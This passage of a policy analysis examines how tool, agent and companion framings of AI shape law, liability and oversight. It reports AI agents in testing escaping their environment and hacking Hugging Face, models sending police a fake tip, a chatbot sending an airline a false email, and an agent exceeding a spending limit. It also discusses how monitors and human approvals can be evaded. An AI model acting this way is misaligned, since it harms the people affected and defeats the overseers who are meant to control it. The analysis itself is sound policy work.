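A definition based on a list of features can also miss an obvious companion. Lily, the character that Sun and Gualeni created with a few lines of instructions, had no stored memory of earlier conversations. If a company sold her as a girlfriend without that memory, AB 1064's definition would not cover her, but the amended GUARD Act would, because she has a persona and claims to be human.

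Hinduja (2026), a criminologist who studies cyberbullying, argues in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That* that the amended GUARD Act still covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. He wants strict rules for companion apps but not for assistants. He reads the Act as treating an assistant as a companion once a teenager tells it she has had a bad day. He also thinks any assistant with a name has a persona and therefore qualifies.

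Hinduja's point about the bad day has some merit. A sympathetic reply could count as a simulated emotional interaction, and the bill doesn't say how many it takes. His point about names is weaker, because a persona alone does not meet the condition. The assistant must also present itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. One that regularly describes itself as software probably doesn't, but "social entity" is vague enough that a court would have to decide.

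EFF, an American digital rights organisation, warns that the bill's definition might also cover a customer-service chatbot that responds kindly to a frustrated customer. The bill excludes software that gives only "contextualized replies" and can't discuss anything beyond a narrow purpose. That should exempt the refund bot, but the exclusion might not apply if the airline built the bot on a general-purpose model and a passenger could get it to discuss their divorce.

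States also differ in how they treat a system's purpose. Washington's companion law exempts AI "used specifically for educational purposes", and Oregon has a similar exemption, K-12 Dive reports. An AI maths tutor that remembers a pupil and asks about her weekend might therefore be exempt in Washington, even though it does everything on AB 1064's list.

### What follows from being a companion

California's SB 243 requires a company to disclose that its companion is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. The company must also publish a procedure for referring suicidal users to crisis services and keep sexually explicit material away from users it knows are minors. Companies must also warn users that companions may not suit some minors, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis of a later bill. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation,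 whichever is greater.

California went further in September 2026, when Newsom signed several laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Washington requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent prolonged emotional relationships between companions and minors.

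The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. On the day it took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult. A typed date of birth would not be enough. The adults in *Large Language Lovers* would lose contact with their AI partners until they produced identification or another accepted proof of age.

Some of the GUARD Act's rules would apply to other chatbots too. Any chatbot the public can use, apart from the narrow ones the bill excludes, would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human, and could not claim to be a therapist or other licensed professional. A company could also be fined up to $250,000 per offence for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that engaged minors in sexual conduct or pressed them to harm themselves.

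Misclassifying a product therefore matters much more under the GUARD Act than in California. If a general assistant is treated as a companion, California lets the company keep offering it to teenagers as long as it follows the safety rules, while the GUARD Act would require the company to shut them out. This helps explain why the argument continued after the committee narrowed the wording.

None of these companion duties would have prevented the false email in the missed-flight example. A year of evening conversations might make the man's chatbot a companion, but the laws deal mainly with self-harm, the protection of children and deception about what the chatbot is. He is an adult who knows he is talking to software, and his dispute with the airline would depend on other law.

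### Bargaining over a definition

SB 243 changed so much in the legislature that some of its supporters and opponents switched sides. CalMatters (2025) reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association first opposed the bill but later supported it, saying the final version avoided "an overbroad ban on AI products". Tech Oversight and Common Sense Media, which campaign for child safety, withdrew their support and backed AB 1064 instead. They objected to SB 243's "industry-friendly exemptions", according to ArcaMax. The industry group TechNet still opposed the bill.

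Once a definition is in a statute, later laws start from it. Two more Californian bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, reuse the existing definition of "companion chatbot". Anyone who dislikes the definition then has to argue for changing it. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of another chatbot bill, the California Broadband & Video Association called the definition too broad and recommended New York's instead. New York's definition depends more on particular features, so companies would find it easier to design products that fall outside it.

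Exemptions can matter as much as the definition. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes a group of similar state bills, all but one of which would exempt chatbots housed within another service. That exemption could cover the chatbots in Meta's and Google's existing apps, while a small company with a stand-alone companion app would have to comply. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. Under these bills, a chatbot's status would depend on where a company had put it, which has little to do with how it talks to a child.

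Industry's objections go beyond self-interest. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns that a patchwork of rules will be hard to follow and won't protect children much better. Ambrose favors parental controls and safeguards against documented harms over bans and age checks. EFF, which is not an industry group, thinks that heavy fines and vague definitions will lead small developers to block young people. It also points out that millions of Americans lack current government identification or an account with a major bank.

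Supporters of the GUARD Act reply that the harm is already happening. The committee approved the bill 22 to 0. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the vote, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office. Hawley told Fox News that the bill had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". In August 2026 it was still waiting for a full Senate vote, and Hinduja noted that the House version kept the original, broader language.

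The unanimous vote shows that senators agreed about protecting children, but it is weak evidence that the definition is good. Hinduja discusses the case of Adam Raine, who reportedly began by asking ChatGPT about homework and came to confide in it over several months. Hinduja concludes that banning a category of product would not have helped, because a long conversation with any assistant can develop this way. But he also wants the definition to depend on how a company built and sold its product, which might leave out an assistant like the one Adam used. His proposal for safety tests that cover long conversations would deal with the problem better, as long as it applied to assistants too.

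Congress could also override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and replace state AI laws. If it became law as written, it might displace the definitions in California and New York, depending on how broadly courts read "AI laws". The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would let states keep stronger protections.

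### Does a companion law make companions normal?

A law that limits relationships with chatbots also gives the chatbots an official name. To narrow the GUARD Act, senators changed its definition and, with it, the wording of its findings. The original findings warned that "artificial intelligence chatbots" could manipulate children's emotions, and the amended findings give the same warning about "artificial intelligence companions". The senators thus adopted "companion", the friendliest word that sellers use for these products.

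An age limit can have a similar effect. A law that bars people under 18 from using companions implies that companions are an ordinary product for adults, as a minimum drinking age does for beer. Opponents of regulation also use the category. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) describes companions as a step beyond chatbots, able to tutor students without judging them and help people process their emotions. Both sides then take the category for granted and argue about who may use companions.

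Naming something in law doesn't always make it respectable. Few people take the legally required warnings on cigarette packets as an endorsement. Traffic rules helped make "jaywalker" a conventional term, and the word still made people ashamed to cross in the wrong place. A companion law might similarly teach parents that these products are risky. The first companion laws are too recent to show whether they do more to make the products respectable or to make them seem risky, and advertising and everyday use will probably influence people more than a statute few of them have read.

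Legislators can't entirely avoid the problem by making companions less human-like. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) argues that a companion needs some human likeness to serve its purpose, and that people see human qualities in machines without meaning to. The paper suggests that both the benefits and the harms increase with the degree of likeness. It also argues that some users become vulnerable only during a relationship, whereas laws such as the European Union's AI Act tend to assume that legislators can identify vulnerable groups beforehand. For example, a man who starts using a chatbot to plan his holidays might depend on it a year later without ever having belonged to a protected group.

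The New Jersey bill's model addresses dependence without creating a companion category. It defines "emotional dependence" by signs such as a user's distress at the prospect of losing access to a chatbot, or reliance on it as a main source of emotional support. Every provider would have to assess its chatbot for this risk. A provider that knew or should have known that a user was under 18 would have to switch off any feature that made the risk unreasonable. These rules would apply to an assistant that users had gradually come to confide in, and no company could avoid them by calling its product something else. But the airline would also have to assess its refund bot for this risk.

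## Who answers when an AI system acts on its own?

So far, the people and companies behind an AI system have had to answer for what it does, since the system can't pay compensation or go to prison. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal refused to let an airline blame its chatbot, and California now bars a similar defence by law. Holding people and companies responsible works fairly well when somebody is claiming money, but less well when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it, because the main American hacking law depends on what somebody knew or intended.

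### Three meanings of "agent"

In the software industry, an AI agent is a kind of program. Philosophers use "agent" for something that acts on purposes of its own, and they disagree about whether any AI system qualifies. In law, an agent is somebody who acts for another person, called the principal. If a shop's buyer orders 200 coats from a supplier, the shop has to pay even if the owner dislikes them.

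Each meaning of "agent" implies that a different party is responsible. The people who made or used software are responsible for what it does, and the principal is largely responsible for a legal agent's deals. Only the philosophical meaning suggests that the agent itself is to blame. A company that says "our AI agent accessed the system" may mean software, but a listener can easily think that something other than the company is to blame.

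In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that "AI agent" be replaced with "OpenAI employee" in reports of the hack. The reports would then read "like a criminal indictment", as Johnson (2026) quotes him in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. The substitution draws attention back to the company, but it also adds a person who could have intended the crime, and prosecutors in the real case would have to find such a person.

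Senator Mark Warner's draft law on AI agents uses two of the meanings of "agent". The Office of Senator Warner's one-page summary, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), uses the software meaning, defining an AI agent as a system that can make decisions "with minimal human oversight in service of a defined goal". But Warner also wants AI agents to operate like fiduciaries, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests first, and legal agents owe their principals this kind of duty. Software can't pay damages for breaking a duty, so such a law also has to name a person or company who will. Warner released the draft for comment on 29 June and had not formally introduced it two days later, according to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026).

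### Air Canada and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022, after his grandmother died. The chatbot on the airline's website told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Air Canada did not allow claims after booking and refused to pay. Business Law Today reports that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had also linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel.

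Moffatt asked British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal to award him $880, the difference between the two fares. Air Canada replied that he had not followed the proper procedure, that he could have found the correct information elsewhere on its website, and that it was not liable for the chatbot's answers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that "in effect" the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" comes from Rivers's summary, so Air Canada may have made the argument less boldly.

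In February 2024 Rivers found that Air Canada owed a duty of care to people who used its chatbot, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

Air Canada would probably have lost under most framings. If a clerk had given the same advice by phone, the airline would normally have been responsible. If the chatbot was a tool, Air Canada was operating it. The airline's argument could work only if the chatbot was an actor in its own right, which would have left Moffatt with a claim against something that had no money to pay him. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law, which had dealt with companies' liability for automated tools that followed fixed programming. The ruling is also a modest precedent,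 because the tribunal hears small claims and its decisions don't bind the courts.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California made the rule general with *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316, which bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Two child-safety groups, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety, sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, referred to cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide", in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

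AB 316 removes one defence but does not decide who pays. An injured person still needs a legal ground for liability, such as carelessness. The defendant can argue that the AI did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, defendants can also point to the fault of others. Suppose the airline in the missed-flight example sued both the man and the chatbot's developer in California. Neither could use the defence that the chatbot had lied on its own. The man could say that the developer had built a chatbot that makes false statements, and the developer could say that the man had given it his email account without checking what it sent. The court could then divide the loss between them.

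The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It may be narrower than it looks, because defendants can still argue about foreseeability. A developer barred from arguing that its agent decided to do something by itself can still argue, using much of the same evidence, that no reasonable developer would have expected the agent to do it. That argument gets weaker each time another agent does something similar.

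The law leaves room for the agent framing. It defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", so the legislature accepted that some systems act with little human direction. A company can still advertise its product as autonomous, as long as it doesn't rely on that autonomy in court to escape blame.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Stanger and Schneier call the test "a poorly controlled experiment". LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that about 1,000 agents took part. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed many other cases in which their agents hacked outside networks while pursuing goals people had set. The targets Senator Josh Hawley named included the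 US Department of Commerce and the Australian government, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*.

Johnson writes that a person who did the same would almost certainly face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. But prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at the companies had told the agents to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not use this law as it stands to bring a charge.

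Hacking isn't the only problem of this kind. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Anthropic disclosed its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing. Stanciuc also cites Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston and warns that current law might hold nobody liable if an agent does something that would be criminal for a person.

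Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, disagrees. He told Johnson that only the first company this happened to could say it had not known what its agents might do. His argument is persuasive about the general risk but less so about a particular break-in. A haulage firm knows that some of its drivers will speed, but not that one is speeding past a school right now. Kajunju's argument fits recklessness, which means taking a known and unjustified risk, better than it fits a law that depends on what the defendant knew about a specific act of access.

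Civil claims often require less proof. In a negligence case, a company can be liable for harm it should have foreseen, even if it didn't know what the agent was doing. AI companies have warned the public for years that their products could be dangerous. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect plaintiffs to quote those warnings to juries. The companies can reply that the warnings show how seriously they took the risk. VandeHei and Allen also expect company lawyers to press for less candour, so the threat of lawsuits could leave the public knowing less about what AI agents do. Businesses that use the agents may also face claims, and Stanciuc notes that it is unclear whether they or the developer would be to blame.

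On 29 September, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in violated the state's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, not money, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI accepts that the breach was serious but says the suit is "completely without merit". Although the order would name the agents, only the company could obey it or be punished for ignoring it.

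### What Congress has proposed

On the day of that lawsuit, Hawley announced plans for a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The next day, he chaired a hearing on "rogue" AI. He said of AI agents that "they're a product", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). On 1 October he and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill has "agent" in its title, but Hawley bases his case for company liability on agents being products.

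The bill would amend the hacking law so that prosecutors would no longer have to show that a company intended a break-in. As 葉 describes it, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The "should have known" standard would fill much of the gap Weil described, but it is a low standard for a crime, especially one for which Murphy wants executives to risk prison. Companies would therefore have good reason to fight that part of the bill.

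Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further on compensation. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue. The difference between the two bills matters most when a careful developer's agent does damage. The hacked company would probably bear the loss under Hawley and Murphy's bill, while the developer would bear it under Trahan's. Ohm's proposal falls between the two. It would impose liability regardless of care only for serious physical injury or death, and would let consumers sue over other losses from an agent's cyberattack.

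The Trump administration agrees that developers should pay but thinks existing law is enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". This assumes that courts would hold the creators liable. Weil and Bailey doubt that they would, at least for acts that would be crimes if a person did them. Ohm is more hopeful about civil courts, because judges have been adapting old liability principles to new situations for centuries. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more concerned that regulation would let China get ahead.

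Neither bill has become law, and reports in October disagreed about whether Hawley and Murphy had introduced theirs. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, while LaCasse wrote that they had announced plans to. The November elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, when all unfinished bills lapse. Democrats are preparing new bills on AI testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the president, who prefers light regulation, could veto any such bill. Trump might accept a liability law more readily than other rules because his own officials argue for liability, but they have argued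 for it as an alternative to new legislation.

### Should an AI agent be a legal person?

Legislators could also fill the gap by making the AI agent itself answerable. They would have to give it some form of legal personhood, the ability to hold rights and duties in law. Companies already have this status, which lets them own property, sign contracts and be sued in their own names, though few people think a company has a mind apart from the people who run it. An AI agent with a similar status could be registered, hold a fund or an insurance policy, and pay for the damage it did.

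The advantage would be greatest when fault is hard to assign. For example, one firm's purchasing agent and another firm's sales agent might agree on a ruinous contract that no human at either firm read. Both firms and both developers might share the blame, and a supplier who lost money could spend years working out whom to sue. A claim against the agent's own fund would be quicker. None of this requires believing that the agent is conscious or acts on purposes of its own.

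The main objection to making AI agents legal persons is that an agent would have only the money somebody gave it. A developer could put a risky agent into a separate legal entity with a small fund, keep the profits, and let the entity go bankrupt after an accident. People have misused companies in this way too, but a company has directors whom a court can fine or imprison. Punishing an agent would achieve little if its developer could start another copy right away. It is also unclear how many persons there would be, since the Hugging Face break-in might have involved 1,000 defendants or one model running 1,000 times.

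Most of the benefits are also available without personhood. Many countries require car owners to carry insurance so that an injured pedestrian can be paid, and the car needs no legal status for that. Legislators could require developers or users of powerful agents to insure them in the same way. Warner's proposed federal registry of trusted agents would give each agent an official record without making it a person. As a way to compensate victims, personhood adds a good deal of risk for little gain. Someone who thinks AI systems can suffer might want legal status to protect them, but that is a separate question from who should pay for a break-in.

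### Who pays for the piano?

Suppose a woman gives a personal AI agent access to her bank card and asks it to look for a second-hand piano for under $1,000 and to check with her before buying. Instead, it buys one for $6,000 from a dealer who doesn't accept returns. Nobody has stolen her card or hacked the agent. She resells the piano for $4,500, losing $1,500. She might recover some of this under card rules or consumer law. Leaving those aside, who bears the loss depends on how the law classifies the agent.

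| How the law treats the AI agent | Does she owe the dealer $6,000? | Who ends up $1,500 worse off? |
|---|---|---|
| Her tool | Yes | She does |
| A defective product | Yes | The developer, if she can prove the defect and claim for a financial loss |
| Her legal agent | Yes, if the dealer reasonably believed it could buy for her | She does, unless the law makes the developer pay |
| A separate entity buying for itself | No | The entity's fund, or whoever can't recover the money if the fund is empty |

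If the agent is her tool, the purchase is hers, just as it would be if she had misread the price on a website and clicked "buy". AB 316 covers people who use AI as well as those who develop it, so if she refused to pay and a Californian dealer sued her, she might not be able to defend herself by arguing that the agent had acted autonomously. She could still argue that the developer was at fault.

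Treating the agent as a defective product lets her pass the loss on to the developer. She would have to show that something was wrong with it, for example that the step requiring her approval had failed. The developer would check whether she had switched that step off. Strict product liability usually covers injuries and damaged property, not purely financial losses, so under existing law she might have to show that the developer was careless or had broken a promise about how the product worked. The AI LEAD Act would cover financial harm directly.

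If the agent is her legal agent, whether she has to pay depends on its authority. She had authorised it to search for a piano, not to buy one. But a principal can also be bound if her own conduct makes an agent appear to have authority it lacks. She had given the agent a working bank card, and the dealer could not have known about the $1,000 limit, so she would probably have to pay. If the agent had told the dealer that she had to approve any purchase, the dealer should have waited, and she could return the piano and get her money back.

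A human agent who ignored instructions would owe the principal compensation. This AI agent has no money, so the comparison helps the woman only if the law makes the developer responsible for the agent's disobedience. A fiduciary duty like the one Warner proposes could also help her, because a human fiduciary normally can't take a secret payment from the other side. Meta plans to charge businesses when Muse helps to complete a sale. If the piano dealer had paid the developer a commission, the woman could ask whether that was why the agent chose a $6,000 piano.

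If the agent is a separate entity and bought the piano for itself, it owes the dealer the price and owes the woman whatever it took from her card. It can repay both if it has a large enough fund. If it doesn't, the loss falls on the woman or the dealer, depending on which of them has the money when the dispute starts. The developer, who could have prevented the purchase by making the approval step work, might pay nothing.

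## How does the framing change the oversight people expect?

People who regard an AI system as a tool expect its user to check what it produces. People who regard it as an agent expect somebody to limit what it can do, watch it and be able to stop it. People who regard it as a companion expect rules about who may talk to it and what it must disclose about itself. Each of these kinds of oversight misses some dangers.

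| Framing | Oversight that seems sufficient | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A trained user who checks the output | Users who trust the system too much or have no time to check |
| Agent | Limited permissions, records, monitoring and a way to stop it | Harm the system does within its permissions; more actions than people can follow |
| Companion | Age checks, disclosure that it isn't human, help in a crisis | Dependence that grows slowly in adults who know it is software |

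### The EU AI Act and the human checker

The European Union's AI Act combines the first two kinds of oversight. The Act defines an AI system, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, as a "machine-based system" with "varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Because recommendations suit a tool and decisions suit an agent, the definition leaves the choice of framing open, though it doesn't mention relationships.

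Reed (2025), in *Human like or a tool?*, proposes to compare the human-like and tool-like language in this Act and the US National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and to ask how that language affects accountability. The paper has no results yet, so the wording of the law is better evidence for now.

The Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

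- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency known as automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

Interpreting and overriding an output suit a tool, because they assume that the output has no effect until somebody uses it. Watching for odd behaviour and pressing a stop button suit an agent. The article also requires more oversight for more autonomous systems.

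Checking an AI system's output is harder than the tool framing suggests. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people often agreed with a chatbot even when it contradicted itself. Suppose a firm has one employee approve 400 rankings of job applicants in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. Approving a ranking takes one click, while overriding it requires a written explanation. If the system has been screening out qualified people, the firm can blame the employee whose name is on every approval, even though the firm set the workload and the developer designed the screen. This kind of human check may protect the firm and the developer better than it protects the applicants.

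*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law on similar grounds, concluding that it focuses on developers and doesn't deal adequately with design and working conditions as causes of over-reliance. It also discusses how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce. An inspector can check whether staff received a warning about automation bias, but not whether they remembered it while reviewing their 300th application.

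The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which uses faces or other physical features to recognise people at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the rule disproportionate, and in those settings a false match could lead to someone losing their liberty.

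A company's framing of its AI system can affect the human oversight it has to provide for. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, oversight of high-risk systems must aim to reduce the risks that arise when people use them for their intended purpose or misuse them in foreseeable ways. The intended purpose depends partly on how the company advertises the system. If a company advertises a high-risk tutoring system as a friend, it may therefore have to plan for pupils who confide in it.

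The Act does less for people who use AI at home. Its definition of a "deployer", the person or organisation using a system, excludes personal use, so the man in the missed-flight example would have no duty to supervise his chatbot. Article 14 is also still untested in practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it applies to one group of high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to another from 2 August 2028.

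### Singapore's rules for supervising agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published guidance specifically for AI agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* advises organisations to decide first what an agent can access and how freely it can act. An agent that can only read a database is less dangerous than one that can change it, and an agent that follows a fixed procedure is more predictable than one that chooses its own steps.

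IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, the agent proposes each step and a person approves it. At the second, the agent and the person work together, and the agent needs approval for significant steps. At the third, the agent needs approval only for critical steps or after a failure. At the fourth, it works alone and people may review its actions afterwards. The first level is close to the tool framing, so an organisation can move the same software from tool towards agent by requiring approval for fewer steps.

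The guidance also recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a person or department responsible for it. Users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have. Organisations should log what agents do, set alerts for unusual behaviour, and be ready to halt an agent until someone has investigated the problem.

IMDA advises organisations to require human approval for irreversible actions, such as sending messages and making payments. Under this advice, the chatbot in the missed-flight example would have had to ask before it emailed the airline. But IMDA also recommends short, clear requests, because people struggle to read long logs. The man could have approved a request like "Send refund request to airline?" without learning about the invented doctor. Limiting the chatbot's permissions wouldn't have caught the lie either, because emailing the airline was part of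 its job. A person or another program would have had to read the email and know that it was false.

IMDA concedes that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It therefore suggests having people approve the important steps while automated systems, including other agents, monitor the rest. This saves labour, but a monitoring agent built on the same model as the agent it checks might miss the same mistakes.

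An update in May changed the description of an agent. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the new version counts access controls, human approvals, logging and monitoring among an agent's core components, so an agent without them would be incomplete. The update also suggests tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. If a reviewer approves nearly everything within two seconds, the agent could be excellent or the reviewer could have stopped reading the requests. An organisation could find out which by including a few requests that it knows are wrong.

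Singapore's approach is some evidence against the view that agent language weakens accountability. IMDA calls the language model the agent's "brain" and writes about agents making decisions, wording of the kind Brookings objects to. But IMDA also holds the organisations that use agents, and the people who oversee them, accountable for what the agents do. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's launch statement, stresses that humans are "ultimately accountable". Human-like wording does less damage when the same document states who is accountable. However, holding overseers accountable is fair only if they have the time and authority to intervene, and the employee with 72 seconds for each applicant does not.

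### Harm that no single message shows

Lawmakers have relied mainly on disclosure, age limits and crisis referrals to make AI companions safer. Teo and colleagues explain why disclosure may achieve less than it seems to. The EU's AI Act puts chatbots in a limited-risk category, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. This assumes that people who know this will act on it, but many people form emotional bonds with chatbots they know to be artificial. Soldiers have also held funerals for damaged bomb-disposal robots, which they probably knew were machines.

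A chatbot's behaviour can also undermine its label. A companion might display a notice that it is AI and then sigh, pause as if to think, or describe a childhood it never had. Teo and colleagues argue that developers could leave out sighs and invented life stories, and people could still connect with the chatbot. They would also like companies to disclose more than the fact that a chatbot is AI, including how they trained it and the possible benefits and dangers of using it.

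Help in a crisis depends on the system detecting it. Teo and colleagues quote OpenAI's admission that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. Companions are meant for long conversations, so their heaviest users may have the least protection.

Some harm may never look like a crisis. Imagine that a woman falls out with her sister and talks about it every evening with an AI companion that is sympathetic and usually agrees with her. Six months later, she has stopped answering her sister's calls. A reviewer reading the messages one by one might find nothing to object to, because each was a reasonable reply to an upset person and the harm came from the pattern. Teo and colleagues call this an "echo chamber of one". Social media can create echo chambers too, but researchers can study public posts,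 while almost nobody sees a private conversation with a chatbot.

In the doctoral thesis *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, Boine (2025) makes a related criticism of EU law, arguing that its ban on manipulative AI is too narrow because it rests on mistaken assumptions about human rationality and free will. Boine uses AI companions to show the harm such a narrow ban can allow. Both works are mainly legal analysis, so they explain how such harm could escape the rules but not how often it happens. Teo and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the interactions researchers have documented were harmless and that many people report benefits.

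Oversight would have to follow a relationship over months to detect slow harm. A company looking for growing dependence might have to analyse conversations that its customers consider private. It could learn something from cruder measures, such as how many hours a day somebody spends with a companion, but these wouldn't show whether a lonely person is feeling better or withdrawing from everyone else. Teo and colleagues call for long-term studies and more openness from companies. Studies of volunteers would intrude less than monitoring every customer, but they would not protect an individual customer who is withdrawing from her family.

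### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Oversight also depends on who controls a system after a customer has bought it. A 2026 court case between the Pentagon and Anthropic raised this question. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused the day before. In March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

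The Pentagon's position has some merit. A military that relies on a model has to know that it will work during an operation, and many people would rather have limits on the use of force set by Congress and elected officials than by a supplier. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court's majority later held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems was a national-security risk.

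Berg's *Anthropic Slams Hegseth's Security Risk Label At DC Circ* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw the designation as retaliation for its refusal to provide technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its lawyer argued that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). According to an early legal analysis in Lawfare, the government had reason to worry about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier, but the designation went further than the law allowed.

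The courts were split too, partly because Hegseth had used two different laws. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on 26 March. Her order temporarily blocked the designation under one of the laws, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026). In April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation under the other. MeriTalk reports that the court was reluctant to take on "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

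The government later told the appeals court that Anthropic's win in California didn't undermine the second designation, because the two were separate actions (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). On 25 September the appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood when Morse wrote on 20 November.

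The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon can be read as one about framing, although the arguments reported from the case concerned procurement law, retaliation and national security. On that reading, the Pentagon's demand fits the tool framing, because a company that sells rifles doesn't choose the targets, and the buyer answers for how soldiers use the rifles. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare fits the agent framing better, because it concerns what Claude might do without a person deciding. Its ban on mass surveillance would make sense under either framing, since a maker can object to what customers do with a tool.

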